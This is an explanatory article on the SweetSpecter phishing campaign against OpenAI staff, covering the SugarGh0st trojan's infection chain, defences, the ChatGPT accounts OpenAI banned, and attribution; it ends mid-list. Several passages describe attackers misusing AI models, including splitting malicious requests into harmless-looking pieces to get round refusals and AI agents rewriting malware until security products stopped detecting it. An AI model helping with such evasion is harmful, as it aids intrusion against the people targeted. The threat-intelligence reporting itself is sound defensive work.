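# The SweetSpecter phishing campaign against OpenAI employees

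## What did SweetSpecter send to OpenAI's staff, and what would have happened if someone had opened it?

In May 2024 a hacking group known as SweetSpecter emailed malware to a small number of employees at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. The sender posed as a ChatGPT user who needed help. Anyone who opened the attached file on a Windows computer would have seen a list of error messages while a hidden program gave the attackers control of the machine. OpenAI, which suspects that the group works from China, disclosed the attempt in October 2024 and said its security systems had blocked the emails.

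### Phishing, trojans and the servers behind them

Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to get people to act against their own security. According to *Phishing Guidance* (2023), a joint handbook from the US security bodies CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, attackers mostly do it to collect login details or to get malicious software running on a victim's computer. SweetSpecter's emails were meant to install malicious software. They were also spear phishing, which MITRE ATT&CK's *Phishing* (2020), an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, defines as phishing aimed at a specific person, company or industry. A spear phishing email goes to only a handful of people, so its story has to fit them, while a bulk phishing email can be crude because the sender needs only a few replies out of thousands.

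The malware was a remote access trojan (RAT), a program that gets onto a computer in disguise and then lets an outsider watch and operate it. The attackers control it through their own server, called a command-and-control (C2) server. The malware connects to that server, receives commands and sends back whatever it has copied. Because the infected computer starts the connection, a company firewall is less likely to block it. Firewalls usually block unexpected connections from outside but let employees' computers reach the internet.

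SweetSpecter's trojan is called SugarGh0st. Cisco Talos, the threat research group of the networking company Cisco, first described it in November 2023, after finding samples apparently meant for Uzbekistan's foreign ministry and people in South Korea. Talos judged it to be a customised version of Gh0st RAT, an older trojan that anyone can adapt because its source code has been public since 2008.

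### From the first files to the disclosure

The attackers had their server's domain ready well before they wrote to anyone at OpenAI. In a June 2024 follow-up, Cisco Talos said the domain was created in March and that computers looked it up until 21 April, but did not say whose computers they were. Proofpoint, a US company that protects other organisations' email, first saw the malicious zip archive, the shortcut file inside it, the script and the decoy document on 8 May 2024.

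Eight days later, on 16 May, Proofpoint published what it knew in its *Security Brief*. It counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom appeared to have a direct connection to "a single leading US-based artificial intelligence organization". It did not name the organisation, as Axios' *Artificial intelligence experts are under cyberattack* (2024) pointed out the next day.

Proofpoint's description of the targets is not quite consistent. The brief opens with a campaign against American organisations in academia, private industry and government service, and only later narrows the targets to people connected with one organisation. Much of the later coverage repeated the broad version, but the narrow one fits better with what OpenAI reported afterwards. Proofpoint established the connection through "open source research", meaning research using public information. There would have been little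 to research if every address had ended in the company's own name, and OpenAI later confirmed that the emails went to both personal and corporate accounts. Proofpoint's count covers only the emails it could see, and OpenAI gave no figure beyond "a small number".

The target's name became public on 9 October 2024, when OpenAI released *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), a report on hackers and propagandists who had tried to use its models. The report includes a case study of SweetSpecter. The web version of that case study, OpenAI's *SweetSpecter* (2024), is dated 1 October, which has caused some confusion. That date probably just stands for the month, since the web version lists the October report as the place of first publication, and OpenAI's *An update on disrupting deceptive uses of AI* (2024), a post dated 9 October, announced that the company was publishing the report "today".

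Proofpoint's brief names no company and OpenAI's report gives no count of targets, so the full picture depends on the two describing the same campaign. The evidence for that is about as good as it could be without a joint statement:

- Both companies give the attachment the same name, "some problems.zip".
- Both found SugarGh0st inside it, behind a shortcut file and a decoy document.
- Both place the emails in May 2024 and describe a sender who complains of trouble with an AI tool.
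- OpenAI printed a redacted image of the email sent to its employees and credited Proofpoint for it.

The last item nearly settles the matter by itself, since Proofpoint could hardly have supplied a picture of an email from some other campaign.

Most of the press took the story from OpenAI's report. Fiegerman (2024), in *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees*, led with the phishing attempt, although it takes up only part of one of the report's eleven case studies. In the article, a Bloomberg story carried by Fortune, Fiegerman placed the attempt in the context of competition between the United States and China over AI, and added that the Chinese government has repeatedly denied US allegations of hacking from its territory. The Washington Times (2024) noted that OpenAI had not said who tipped it off about the emails. SC Media, a trade publication, covered the campaign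 in its own section, alongside an Iranian group's use of ChatGPT.

Tom's Hardware mistook "SweetSpecter" for the name of a phishing method, dated the Talos findings a year late, and reported more than twenty cyberattacks, "all created via ChatGPT". OpenAI's figure of more than twenty included operations and deceptive networks of every kind, and eight of the eleven case studies involve no hacking, only things like fake commenters and spam. OpenAI also did not report that ChatGPT had written the email or the malware that its employees received. SweetSpecter did have ChatGPT accounts, which OpenAI banned, but its use of them was separate from the phishing attempt.

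### The email and the decoy

The lure, meaning the story or document used to persuade a target to open the malicious file, was a request for help. Dark Reading's *US AI Experts Targeted in SugarGh0st RAT Campaign* (2024) gives the fullest description of the email. The sender claimed to have run into problems with a particular AI tool and asked the recipient to answer the questions in an attached document or pass them on to the relevant technical staff. According to Axios, the sender also claimed to rely on the tool for work. The message came from a free email account.

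Posing as a customer was a shrewd choice against a company like OpenAI, because ChatGPT has so many users that a stranger writing in about an error is ordinary. Most spear phishers have to fake a relationship with their target. STS's *SugarGh0st RAT attacks Kazakhstan* (2024) describes how attackers who sent SugarGh0st to a Kazakh government agency in late December 2023 set up a Yahoo address that imitated one belonging to the press service. An attacker posing as a customer doesn't need to imitate anyone, since staff don't expect to recognise a customer's name and would expect a customer to use a free email account.

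Using a free email account would also most likely have got the message past one of the standard defences that MITRE ATT&CK recommends, which is to check whether a message really comes from the domain it claims to come from. Those checks catch forged senders, but this message came from a genuine account. Filtering therefore had to rely on the attachment or on what defenders already knew about the sender.

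The request to forward the questions could also have helped the attackers reach employees with more valuable access. Someone in sales or communications may have no access worth stealing, but might well pass a bug report to an engineer who does. The engineer would then receive the file from a colleague. Whether the attackers planned this is a guess, though Proofpoint found their interest in reaching "technical personnel" notable.

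After clicking, the target would have seen a decoy, which OpenAI described as a Word document listing what looked like error and service messages from ChatGPT. The email had promised this, so the target would have had little reason to suspect anything and might have started writing a reply.

Earlier users of SugarGh0st had also matched their documents to their readers. The 2023 samples that Cisco Talos examined included an Uzbek text about a presidential decree on technical regulation and, for Korean readers, a forged Microsoft account notice, cryptocurrency news and a guide to computer maintenance. Most of the decoys in Cisco Talos's June 2024 follow-up were scanned government papers, many connected with foreign ministries or embassies.

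### From the zip file to the attackers' server

Proofpoint found that the May 2024 attack followed the second of two infection chains that Talos had described six months earlier. Talos's longer analysis therefore explains much of what would have happened on an OpenAI employee's computer.

The zip archive came first. An archive is a container for other files, and attackers use it because a simple mail filter checks the container but not its contents. This is the best point to stop the attack, because nothing has run yet. MITRE ATT&CK notes that some scanners can open and inspect compressed files, and advises organisations to block types of attachment that nobody needs to receive by email. CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC give much the same advice. Both sources list the same four file types as examples, all of them kinds of Windows program. An administrator who blocked only those four would not have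 blocked the shortcut file used in this attack.

The archive contained a shortcut (LNK) file. A shortcut is normally a desktop icon that points to a program stored elsewhere, but it can also contain commands that Windows runs when the user opens it. In the 2023 version, the attackers disguised the shortcut as a document. Once the target opened it, the rest of the attack ran automatically. The decision to open it was therefore an alert employee's last chance to stop the attack, which is why both sets of guidance recommend training.

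Proofpoint found that the new shortcut was nearly identical to the ones Talos had published, including the same falsified timestamps. Security software with a signature for the old files would have had a fair chance of catching the new one.

The shortcut's commands extracted and ran a script, a small program written in JavaScript. The script contained the decoy, a helper tool and the encrypted trojan, all encoded as text. It did not have to download anything at this stage, so a web traffic filter would have had nothing to detect. One defence that the US agencies recommend is an allowlist, a list of the programs that may run on a company's machines, but it helps here only if it covers scripts. In the 2023 attacks, Cisco Talos saw the script run through a tool that comes with Windows, so an allowlist that allows all Windows components would not have blocked that tool.

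The decoy then appeared on the screen while the script loaded the trojan in the background. Scripts cannot ordinarily use the deeper functions of Windows, so the attackers included DynamicWrapperX, a legitimate utility that makes those functions available. The script used it to run a fragment of machine code, which decrypted SugarGh0st, decompressed it and loaded it into the computer's memory. This method was meant to conceal the trojan, which existed on the disk only in encrypted form, so an antivirus program that checks only stored files would find no readable malware to compare with its records.

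The helper tool was a weak point for the attackers because Proofpoint had a record of the same file from February 2022 and knew it from other attacks. Finding it on an office computer would not prove that SweetSpecter had been there, but it would be a good reason to look closer. MITRE ATT&CK recommends watching for the whole sequence: an attachment arrives, new files appear on the disk, an unusual process starts, and then the computer contacts an unfamiliar address. Any one of these events can be innocent, but all of them in that order point to an attack.

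A program that runs only in memory disappears when the computer shuts down. To run again after a restart, the script added itself to the list of programs that Windows launches when the user logs in, a technique known as persistence. The entry's name imitated that of a real Windows component, and in the May 2024 sample the attackers had replaced the letter O in that name with a zero. A tool that reports changes to the startup list would show the new entry, and removing it is part of any clean-up.

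Finally, the trojan tried to contact the attackers' server, every ten seconds in the sample that Cisco Talos analysed. Once connected, it sent a fixed signal to show that it was active, followed by the computer's name, Windows version and drives, and a code for the campaign. It then waited for commands. These regular patterns make the traffic easier to recognise, and Proofpoint released detection rules for both the signal and the server's address. Defenders can also stop computers from looking up known malicious addresses, as the US agencies advise. That would have cut the attackers off from the trojan, but SugarGh0st could still have recorded keystrokes, because it starts doing so before it contacts a server.

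All of these steps depend on Windows, so the shortcut would have done nothing on a Mac. OpenAI did not say what kind of computers the targeted employees used, and some of them may have used ones that this attack could not infect.

### What SugarGh0st can do

If the infection chain had run to completion, the attackers would have had roughly the same control over the computer as someone sitting at the keyboard. The version of the malware that Cisco Talos analysed in 2023 accepted about forty commands. It could log keystrokes, including passwords, take screenshots and use the camera. It could search for, copy, move and delete files, send them to the server and receive new ones, including further tools. It could move the mouse, stop other programs, run any command the attackers chose and restart the machine. It could also clear the Windows event logs, which investigators use to work out what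 happened.

That last ability is one reason to follow another piece of advice from CISA, NSA, FBI and MS-ISAC, which is to withhold administrator rights from ordinary users. Windows does not let an ordinary account erase the security log, so a trojan running with a limited user's rights would have had a harder time hiding its activity.

Proofpoint listed three main differences in the May 2024 sample: the altered name in the startup list, a different server, and a smaller set of commands. It did not say which commands were missing, but it confirmed that the keystroke logging, the signal to the server and the methods for sending out stolen data were unchanged. OpenAI mentioned screenshots, data theft and running arbitrary commands. Neither company mentioned the camera or the clearing of logs, so the trojan sent to OpenAI probably had those two abilities, but this is unconfirmed. The missing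 commands hardly matter in practice, because an attacker who can run any command can make up for most of them.

A trojan of this kind on an employee's laptop would have given the attackers that person's files and whatever the person typed or had on screen. Whether they could then have reached source code or the company's models would have depended on the employee's access and on OpenAI's internal barriers, which OpenAI did not describe in its account of the case.

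Proofpoint judged that neither the malware nor the attack chain was technically sophisticated. The trojan descends from code that has been public since 2008, the helper tool was already known from other attacks, and the infection chain had been published six months earlier. OpenAI, however, concluded from the episode that companies must share intelligence to stay ahead of "sophisticated adversaries".

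Proofpoint's analysts were struck by the choice of targets, which they called extremely narrow. They had seen only a handful of SugarGh0st campaigns since November 2023, against a US telecommunications company, an international media organisation and a South Asian government body, and almost all the recipients' addresses appeared to be publicly available. The attackers had apparently put their effort into choosing recipients and writing the messages. That is a sensible way to gain initial access, because an old trojan is enough if the story persuades someone to open the file, and the attackers reveal nothing secret if the attempt is discovered. Proofpoint similarly concluded that even operators of highly targeted campaigns may rely on commodity tools to get in.

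## How was the campaign detected and blocked, and what were the attackers doing on ChatGPT?

In May 2024 an outside party that OpenAI calls only "a credible source" told the company that the source's security team had seen SweetSpecter emailing malicious attachments to OpenAI employees at their work and personal addresses. OpenAI's security team contacted the employees it believed had been targeted and found that existing controls had kept the emails out of their corporate inboxes. It then analysed the campaign's infrastructure (the servers and internet addresses the attackers relied on) and found a cluster of ChatGPT accounts using the same infrastructure, which OpenAI banned.

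OpenAI's email controls had apparently blocked the emails before anyone at the company knew there was a campaign. This is normal, because a mail filter can reject a dangerous file without anyone knowing who sent it or why. A tip later connected the blocked emails to a known hacking group and revealed that other emails had gone to addresses outside OpenAI's control.

### The source of the tip and the missing details

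OpenAI has never named the source of the warning, and either Proofpoint or Yahoo would fit its description. Proofpoint is the more obvious candidate because it published its findings that same month and later supplied the picture of the email. But it did not say that it had warned the target, and it thanked a threat team at Yahoo for helping with the investigation. Yahoo runs a large free email service, so its staff could also have seen messages going to or from personal accounts.

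OpenAI also relied on "a credible source" to judge that the banned accounts likely belonged to SweetSpecter, and did not say whether this was the same source. Readers cannot check this outside assessment. OpenAI itself found infrastructure shared by the accounts and the group, which is good evidence, but hackers often rent servers or hide behind commercial services that other people use too, so "likely" seems the right word.

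Microsoft's *Staying ahead of threat actors in the age of AI* (February 2024) described an earlier use of this method. Microsoft analysts identified the infrastructure of known hacking groups and passed the details to OpenAI, which could then look for the same groups among its users.

OpenAI did not say how many employees were targeted, how many accounts it banned, when those accounts were opened or how long they had been active. It also did not identify the control that stopped the emails, so other companies would not know which defence to copy. The control might have been a filter that inspects zip archives, a rule against shortcut files or a block on the sender.

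### The emails to personal accounts

In the summary of its October 2024 report, OpenAI said the attempts on both personal and corporate addresses were unsuccessful, and it ended the case study by saying that its security mechanisms had blocked the emails "before they reached employee inboxes". But its only specific finding is about corporate email. OpenAI's filters could not have stopped a message to an employee's personal account, because such a message never passes through OpenAI's systems.

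Those emails must have failed for some other reason. The email provider may have filtered them, the employees may have ignored them, or someone may have opened the file on a computer that the malware could not infect. OpenAI hasn't explained how it knows that nobody fell for the emails, but the claim is probably sound, because its security team was in touch with the employees and presumably asked.

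Personal email is hard for any employer to defend. On its own mail system, a company can test attachments before delivery, search every mailbox for copies of a malicious message and delete them. It can't do this for private accounts, and it usually can't tell that a message has arrived. If an employee opens the attachment on a home computer, that computer probably lacks the company's monitoring software too, but it may still hold work passwords or files.

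The British cyber security agency NCSC warns in *Cyber security for high-risk individuals* (2024) that attackers may see personal accounts and devices as "easier" targets. According to a joint government advisory on the website of IC3, the FBI's internet crime centre, the Russian group Star Blizzard has mostly written to its targets' personal email addresses, possibly to get around the controls on corporate networks. Rob Joyce, then head of cybersecurity at the NSA, said that such accounts can still yield sensitive information, "but often with a lower security bar". Google Threat Intelligence Group, in *Threats to the defense industrial base*, also reported attacks on defence contractors' personal email, among other approaches to staff that companies often don't see.

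SweetSpecter emailed employees at both their work and personal addresses. It may have been trying to avoid OpenAI's filters, or it may have used every address it could find. The emails to personal addresses might have made an alert recipient suspicious, because a ChatGPT user with an error message has no obvious reason to know an employee's private address.

An employer can do little here except give advice and make it easy to ask for help. NCSC tells people at risk to use employer-managed accounts and devices for work, and to tell the employer's IT support if they click a suspicious link, even on a personal device. Without such a report, or an outside warning like the one OpenAI received, the employer may never find out about the attack.

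### What the accounts asked for

OpenAI published twelve examples of what the banned accounts had asked ChatGPT. The examples are sorted into five of the nine categories that Microsoft proposed in its February 2024 post for attackers' use of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. Microsoft wanted to give defenders a common vocabulary, and suggested adding the categories to the MITRE ATT&CK catalogue or to ATLAS, a related catalogue about AI systems. Most of the categories describe a familiar part of a hacker's work, such as reconnaissance, done with an LLM's help.

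| Category | Examples | What the accounts asked about |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 5 | Known flaws in various software, including how to find systems still open to one called Log4Shell; website software popular abroad; how internet-wide scanners work |
| Vulnerability research | 2 | Using an existing tool to place a backdoor on a server; ways to attack a well-known car manufacturer's systems |
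| Scripting | 2 | Code for sending text messages; fixing an add-on for a security tool |
| Development | 1 | Fixing part of a larger program that sends text messages to chosen numbers |
| Social engineering | 2 | Topics that would interest government employees, and attachment names less likely to get blocked; new versions of a job recruitment message |

The number of examples in each category is a poor guide to how the group divided its time, because OpenAI presented the list as "some examples" and the categories overlap. OpenAI put two very similar requests about text messages under different headings. Microsoft had counted a North Korean group's questions about a publicly known Windows flaw as vulnerability research, whereas OpenAI counted SweetSpecter's questions about publicly known flaws as reconnaissance. OpenAI's summary of the case also mentions "anomaly detection evasion", but none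 of the twelve examples has that label; the question about attachment names comes closest.

Only that question and the recruitment message clearly relate to phishing. The text message programs might too, since phishing can also be done by text, but OpenAI did not say what the messages were for. None of the twelve examples concerns OpenAI, its employees or a fake request for ChatGPT support. Government employees and job seekers are also different audiences from the people who received the May emails. The examples are therefore evidence of the group's other work, much of which seems to have involved looking for ways into other organisations' servers.

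It is also unclear how much ChatGPT helped the group. OpenAI wrote that the accounts were using its models "to try to" complete these tasks, but did not say which requests ChatGPT answered and which it refused. Microsoft had given more detail about Salmon Typhoon, a Chinese state-affiliated group, saying that the model had declined to help it write potentially malicious code.

OpenAI's investigators used ChatGPT to sort, translate and summarise what the attackers had typed. The company said AI tools had cut some steps of the analysis in its investigations from days to minutes, though the work still needed a lot of human judgement.

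### Did ChatGPT make the group more capable?

OpenAI concluded that its models did not appear to give the group "novel capabilities or directions" that it could not have found in public sources. The published examples support this, since Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software, had been public since December 2021, and anyone can look up how a scanner works. Microsoft, OpenAI's close partner, similarly reported in February 2024 that neither company had yet seen particularly novel attack techniques result from attackers' use of AI.

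But ChatGPT's help could have been useful without being novel. A chatbot may answer a hacker's question faster than a search engine would, and it can debug the hacker's own code, which a search engine can't. OpenAI, which was judging its own product, did not try to estimate how much time the group saved or report whether any of ChatGPT's answers ended up in a real attack.

The conclusion is also limited to 2024 models. That year, OpenAI linked its wider findings to its assessment that GPT-4o did not materially improve anyone's ability to exploit real-world vulnerabilities. Two later reports give some indication of how far that judgement still holds.

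The first is a close parallel. *Cyber Operation* (OpenAI, October 2025) described a cluster of banned accounts whose activity overlapped with two publicly reported hacking groups and looked consistent with Chinese intelligence priorities. The users wrote phishing emails in Chinese, English and Japanese, and worked on malware and the encrypted connections it would use. The link between ChatGPT and actual phishing was more direct than in the SweetSpecter case, because at least one email address used to register an account had reportedly also sent phishing messages.

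OpenAI again found no novel offensive capability, but this time it said the users had gained "incremental efficiency", with fewer language mistakes, quicker code and faster fixes when something failed. They were still careless in places. They discussed encryption in detail but then used a simple fixed key, and they left implausible contact details in their email signatures.

OpenAI's full report from that month, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), shows the limits of refusals through the case of a Russian-speaking developer who was building a remote access trojan, the same type of malware that SweetSpecter sent. ChatGPT refused the openly malicious requests, so the developer asked for harmless-looking pieces of code and probably assembled them elsewhere.

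Attackers' use of AI had changed a great deal by September 2026. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, in which attackers used its Claude models. In most of the hacking cases, AI carried out or coordinated the attack instead of just answering questions. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 had automated much of its phishing. Its AI workflows registered web domains, set up the servers, sent the emails and watched for victims whose computers connected back. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the instructions.

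GTG-20006 had AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, check whether security products could detect its malware. If a product detected it, the agents rewrote the malware until the product no longer recognised it. A signature for older files might have caught SweetSpecter's shortcut file, which had barely changed, but a group like GTG-20006 might make such a signature out of date within hours.

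Anthropic's report also describes a Chinese-speaking group, which it calls GTG-10007, that included two undergraduates at a university in Hunan. The group used Claude to search around the clock for unknown flaws in security products, and one of its workflows found more than a dozen possible new flaws in a month. By contrast, SweetSpecter's accounts asked ChatGPT how to find systems with a flaw from 2021.

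These were the most notable cases that Anthropic found, not typical ones, and they involved Claude and other hacking groups. They do not prove OpenAI wrong about SweetSpecter in 2024, but they make it unsafe to assume that a similar group would gain equally little from AI today. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) similarly describes attackers using AI in everything from reconnaissance to their work inside a victim's network.

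OpenAI's 2024 wording would nearly fit the 2026 cases. Anthropic found that none of the operations depended on an entirely new technique. The attackers still used stolen passwords, unpatched devices and phishing, but AI now did much of the work, and individual operators could handle dozens of victims at once. That change in scale and labour now matters more than whether a technique is new.

### What an AI company can see that others miss

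OpenAI argued from its 2024 cases that attackers mostly used its models in an intermediate phase of their work. They already had internet access, email addresses and social media accounts, but had not yet released a finished product, such as malware or a set of posts. Email and internet providers can see the preparations, social media platforms can see the results, and an AI company may see what happens in between. Axios' *OpenAI report details election interference efforts, hoaxes* (2024) relayed the same point, that attackers used the tools for one step in larger campaigns.

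OpenAI's best example is an Iranian influence operation known as STORM-2035. In August 2024, Microsoft published web domains belonging to the operation. OpenAI used them to find related ChatGPT accounts and saw that the same people were writing posts for X and Instagram. OpenAI shared its findings with other companies, and Meta then linked the Instagram account to a 2021 Iranian campaign, a connection nobody had made publicly before.

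The SweetSpecter case supports a weaker version of the argument. OpenAI did not report any early warning from its position in the middle. The attackers had already sent their malware when OpenAI received the tip, and OpenAI found their ChatGPT accounts by working backwards from the attack. OpenAI also traced the accounts of CyberAv3ngers, an Iranian group in the same report, after a tip-off.

OpenAI may have missed the accounts partly because their requests looked ordinary. Security staff ask about Log4Shell and debug scanning tools every day, and recruiters rewrite job messages. OpenAI later described such requests as a "gray zone", where the same words can come from an innocent user or an attacker, and said that it therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single requests. Outside evidence, such as a server address that also appears in a phishing campaign, can show which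 kind of user sent them.

Once OpenAI had found the accounts, it could see that the same group was apparently interested in a car manufacturer, government employees and sending text messages to chosen numbers. Proofpoint, which had the emails and the malware, could not see this. The information could have been valuable to the people concerned, but OpenAI did not say whether it had warned them.

This shows the practical value of sharing threat intelligence. In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI called sharing across the industry "a force multiplier" and acknowledged that its own investigations benefit greatly from other companies' work. Microsoft had already promised in 2024 to notify other AI providers when it saw attackers using their services. By 2026 rival AI companies were also sharing tips. For example, Anthropic found a Kenyan influence operation after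 OpenAI warned it about repeat offenders on ChatGPT.

Proofpoint's May 2024 brief included file fingerprints, the server's address and detection rules, which any security team could use to search its own systems. OpenAI's case study, published almost five months later, included no such details, although OpenAI may have shared them privately.

Sharing also works only among companies that take part. The Chinese-language users OpenAI banned in 2025 had been looking into automating their phishing further with DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model. OpenAI could not confirm whether they went ahead, or with which model.

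## Who is SweetSpecter, and how strong is the link to China?

SweetSpecter is almost certainly the group that Cisco Talos calls SneakyChef, which has used SugarGh0st since August 2023, mostly against governments. The hackers probably speak Chinese. Whether they work for the Chinese state is much less certain, and nobody has publicly tied them to a particular agency or contractor.

"The link to China" often covers three claims that rest on different evidence. Analysts can compare servers and files to show that one operator ran several attacks. To show that the operator speaks Chinese or works from China, they need traces such as comments in code or regular working hours. Tying the operator to the Chinese state is harder still and usually takes a connection to a known agency or contractor, or a list of targets that makes sense only for that government.

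### The names

Security companies each give hacking groups their own names because each company sees a different part of the groups' activity. Google noted when describing its own naming system that no two organisations have exactly the same view of the threats. The names in this case are unusually confusing because two companies picked the same word for different things within a week.

On 16 May 2024 Proofpoint called the attackers UNK_SweetSpecter. The prefix "UNK_" marks an activity cluster, a set of attacks that analysts group by shared tools or servers before they can say who is behind them. Proofpoint gives a cluster a numbered name only after seeing enough of its activity.

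Unit 42's *Operation Diplomatic Specter*, published on 23 May, uses the name SweetSpecter for a backdoor, a program that gives hackers hidden access to a computer. Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, chose the name because the backdoor resembles SugarGh0st. Proofpoint did not explain its own label, but the two companies probably made the same pun on "sugar" and "ghost".

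The prefixes are easy to misread because Unit 42 and Proofpoint use UNK differently. Unit 42 uses UNK when the attackers' motive is unknown and STA when it suspects a state motive. Proofpoint's UNK_ doesn't mean that the motive is unknown.

In June 2024 Cisco Talos gave the users of SugarGh0st a second name, SneakyChef. OpenAI then called the group that had emailed its employees "SweetSpecter", which is Proofpoint's name without the prefix.

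| Name | Used by | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| UNK_SweetSpecter | Proofpoint | The cluster behind the SugarGh0st attacks |
| SneakyChef | Cisco Talos | The group that uses SugarGh0st |
| SweetSpecter | OpenAI | The group that phished its employees |
| SweetSpecter | Unit 42 | A backdoor |
| Operation Diplomatic Specter | Unit 42 | The spying campaign in which Unit 42 found that backdoor |
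| CL-STA-0043, later TGR-STA-0043 | Unit 42 | The hackers behind that campaign, whom Unit 42 has since renamed Phantom Taurus |

### Did one group carry out the SugarGh0st attacks?

The best evidence linking the campaign to earlier SugarGh0st activity comes from the servers. The trojan sent to OpenAI's staff connected to a new domain, and Proofpoint found that this domain had briefly shared an IP address with an older SugarGh0st domain made to look like Google Drive. All the servers Proofpoint identified also appeared to be in the same hosting network.

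The older domain connects several other attacks. Kazakhstan's State Technical Service (STS) found that the trojan sent to a Kazakh government agency in December 2023 used it. Most of the samples in Cisco Talos's June 2024 investigation also used it. Computers were still looking the domain up in mid-May 2024, six months after Talos had exposed it, so the attackers had not abandoned it. Talos also listed the new domain among those SneakyChef was using.

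The shared internet address is weak evidence by itself, because a hosting company may put many unrelated customers on one machine. But both domains also controlled the same uncommon trojan, and the shortcut file from May 2024 was nearly identical to the ones from 2023. Someone could have copied the shortcut from Talos's published research, but that would not explain why the domains shared a server.

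Talos wrote that the attack on the AI organisation showed "wider adoption" of SugarGh0st. It more likely meant a wider range of targets than a second group using it, because Talos attributed the earlier attacks to SneakyChef and described no other user. The evidence is weaker for the American telecommunications company and the two other earlier targets that Proofpoint listed, because Proofpoint did not publish the files or servers from each of those attacks.

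### Is it also the group behind Operation Diplomatic Specter?

OpenAI's description of SweetSpecter implies that it is the group behind Operation Diplomatic Specter. OpenAI wrote that earlier reports described the group as focusing on "political entities in the Middle East, Africa and Asia", the same words Unit 42 used to summarise the operation's targets. OpenAI's account links to Unit 42's report twice, and to Talos and Proofpoint once each.

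But Unit 42 did not say that the hackers it described used SugarGh0st. Those hackers had spied on at least seven government bodies since late 2022, mostly by breaking into mail servers and searching for subjects such as military operations, the oil exporters' group OPEC and President Xi. They sometimes copied whole archived inboxes. They got in through known flaws in Microsoft Exchange, a mail server program, and did not need anyone to open an attachment.

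The evidence for a connection comes from the code. Unit 42 found that the backdoor it calls SweetSpecter and SugarGh0st stored information under some of the same entries in the Windows registry, a database of settings, and labelled campaigns by month and year in the same format. Both programs borrow from Gh0st RAT, but that does not fully explain the match. Cisco Talos compared SugarGh0st with the original Gh0st RAT and listed a search for one group of these registry entries among SugarGh0st's custom additions. The two programs may therefore share a developer, or one program's developer may have had access to the other's code.

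Even then, different groups could be using them. In May 2026 Cisco Talos described a China-linked group, UAT-8302, that used several custom malware families already known from other China-linked groups. Unit 42 concluded that SweetSpecter and TunnelSpecter, another backdoor from the same campaign, had the same author, but it did not conclude this about SugarGh0st.

None of the domains or internet addresses that Unit 42 published in May 2024 matches those Proofpoint gave for the SugarGh0st attacks, which suggests that the two companies were describing different groups. In September 2025 Unit 42 had enough evidence to treat the hackers it was tracking as a distinct group and renamed them Phantom Taurus. It said nobody had seen their specific servers in other groups' operations. It listed SweetSpecter among their malware but did not mention SugarGh0st, SneakyChef or OpenAI.

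The Hacker News (2024) reported that Unit 42 described two clusters, CL-STA-0043 and CL-STA-0002, as different but overlapping and "connected to each other". Both had used a password-stealing tool called Ntospy. Unit 42's remark was not about the people using SugarGh0st, though it could be misread that way.

Malpedia, a malware catalogue run by the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE, also lists the groups separately. Its *CL-STA-0043* page lists only Phantom Taurus and TGR-STA-0043 as other names for Unit 42's group, and its *SneakyChef* page lists no other names. This is weak support because the catalogue mostly gathers what security companies have published, but it suggests that no well-known report treats the two as one group.

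OpenAI probably merged two groups because of the shared word. Its unnamed source may have had private evidence that the groups are the same, but OpenAI did not say so. OpenAI's account fits SneakyChef better, because it says the group also sent spear phishing emails to "governments around the world", whereas the hackers Unit 42 described broke in through servers.

Other companies have since repeated the mix-up. *Sweet Specter*, a profile by FortiGuard Labs, the research arm of the security company Fortinet, combines the phishing of OpenAI with the Exchange flaws and TunnelSpecter. Its only reference is OpenAI's report, whose case study mentions neither the flaws nor TunnelSpecter. A company that relied on this profile might patch its mail server and think it was protected against SweetSpecter, but the attack on OpenAI did not use those flaws.

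### Do the hackers speak Chinese, and are they in China?

Cisco Talos judged in November 2023, with low confidence, that a Chinese-speaking attacker was behind SugarGh0st. Its most direct evidence was the metadata of two decoy documents, where the "last modified by" field held names in Simplified Chinese. One name means roughly "sing lightly, croon", and the other is apparently that of a Chinese novelist.

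Careless attackers do leave such traces, but anyone can type any name into that field. The attackers might also have taken the documents from someone else, since at least some of the decoys reused published text. Simplified Chinese is standard in Singapore as well as mainland China, so even genuine names would not show where the attackers were.

The use of Gh0st RAT is even weaker evidence. A Chinese group called the C.Rufus Security Team wrote the original version, and the tool remains popular with Chinese-speaking hackers, but its source code is public. Unit 42, which found Gh0st RAT in its own investigation, warned that such tools alone cannot establish a Chinese link because other attackers can get them too.

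In May 2024 Proofpoint confirmed that it had found the same language traces in earlier attacks by the cluster. This makes it less likely that the names in Talos's samples were a fluke. But Proofpoint said it had no further intelligence "to strengthen this attribution", so its finding supports Talos's observation but doesn't add a new kind of evidence.

Cisco Talos raised its confidence to medium in June 2024. It cited the attackers' language preferences, their use of Gh0st RAT variants and their choice of targets, and said the language in a newly found self-extracting archive supported its earlier view. By April 2025 its confidence was high, according to *SneakyChef Espionage Campaign*, the summary of a Taipei conference talk by Talos researcher Raghuprasad. The summary gives almost the same three reasons as the June report, so it does not explain why confidence rose, although the talk was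 due to cover the signs of the group's origin.

The targets are odd evidence of language, because an interest in foreign ministries does not show what language a hacker speaks. Talos also had only low confidence that most of the ministries on its June 2024 list were targets, since it had inferred them from the decoy documents. The list can therefore add little support to a medium-confidence judgement.

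All of these Talos judgements concern language. OpenAI went further by calling the group "suspected China-based", a claim about location for which it published no evidence. The outside assessment it cited was about who owned the banned ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI may have had unpublished evidence, such as the hours when the accounts were active.

Unit 42 did publish evidence of that kind, but about Phantom Taurus. Those hackers typed their commands between nine and five in a time zone that includes China, left comments in Mandarin in their scripts, and rented some servers from Chinese providers, which sold a few of their services only in yuan. They also used a pool of servers that Unit 42 had seen only Chinese state hackers use. This is a much stronger case than anyone has published about the SugarGh0st group, so a reader who treats the two groups as the same will overestimate how much is known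 about the people who sent phishing emails to OpenAI employees.

### Do they work for the Chinese state?

The group's choice of targets is the main reason to suspect that it does. Cisco Talos's June 2024 list of potential targets included:

- the foreign ministries of Angola, Turkmenistan, Kazakhstan, India and Latvia
- Angola's fisheries and agriculture ministries
- Saudi Arabia's embassy in Abu Dhabi

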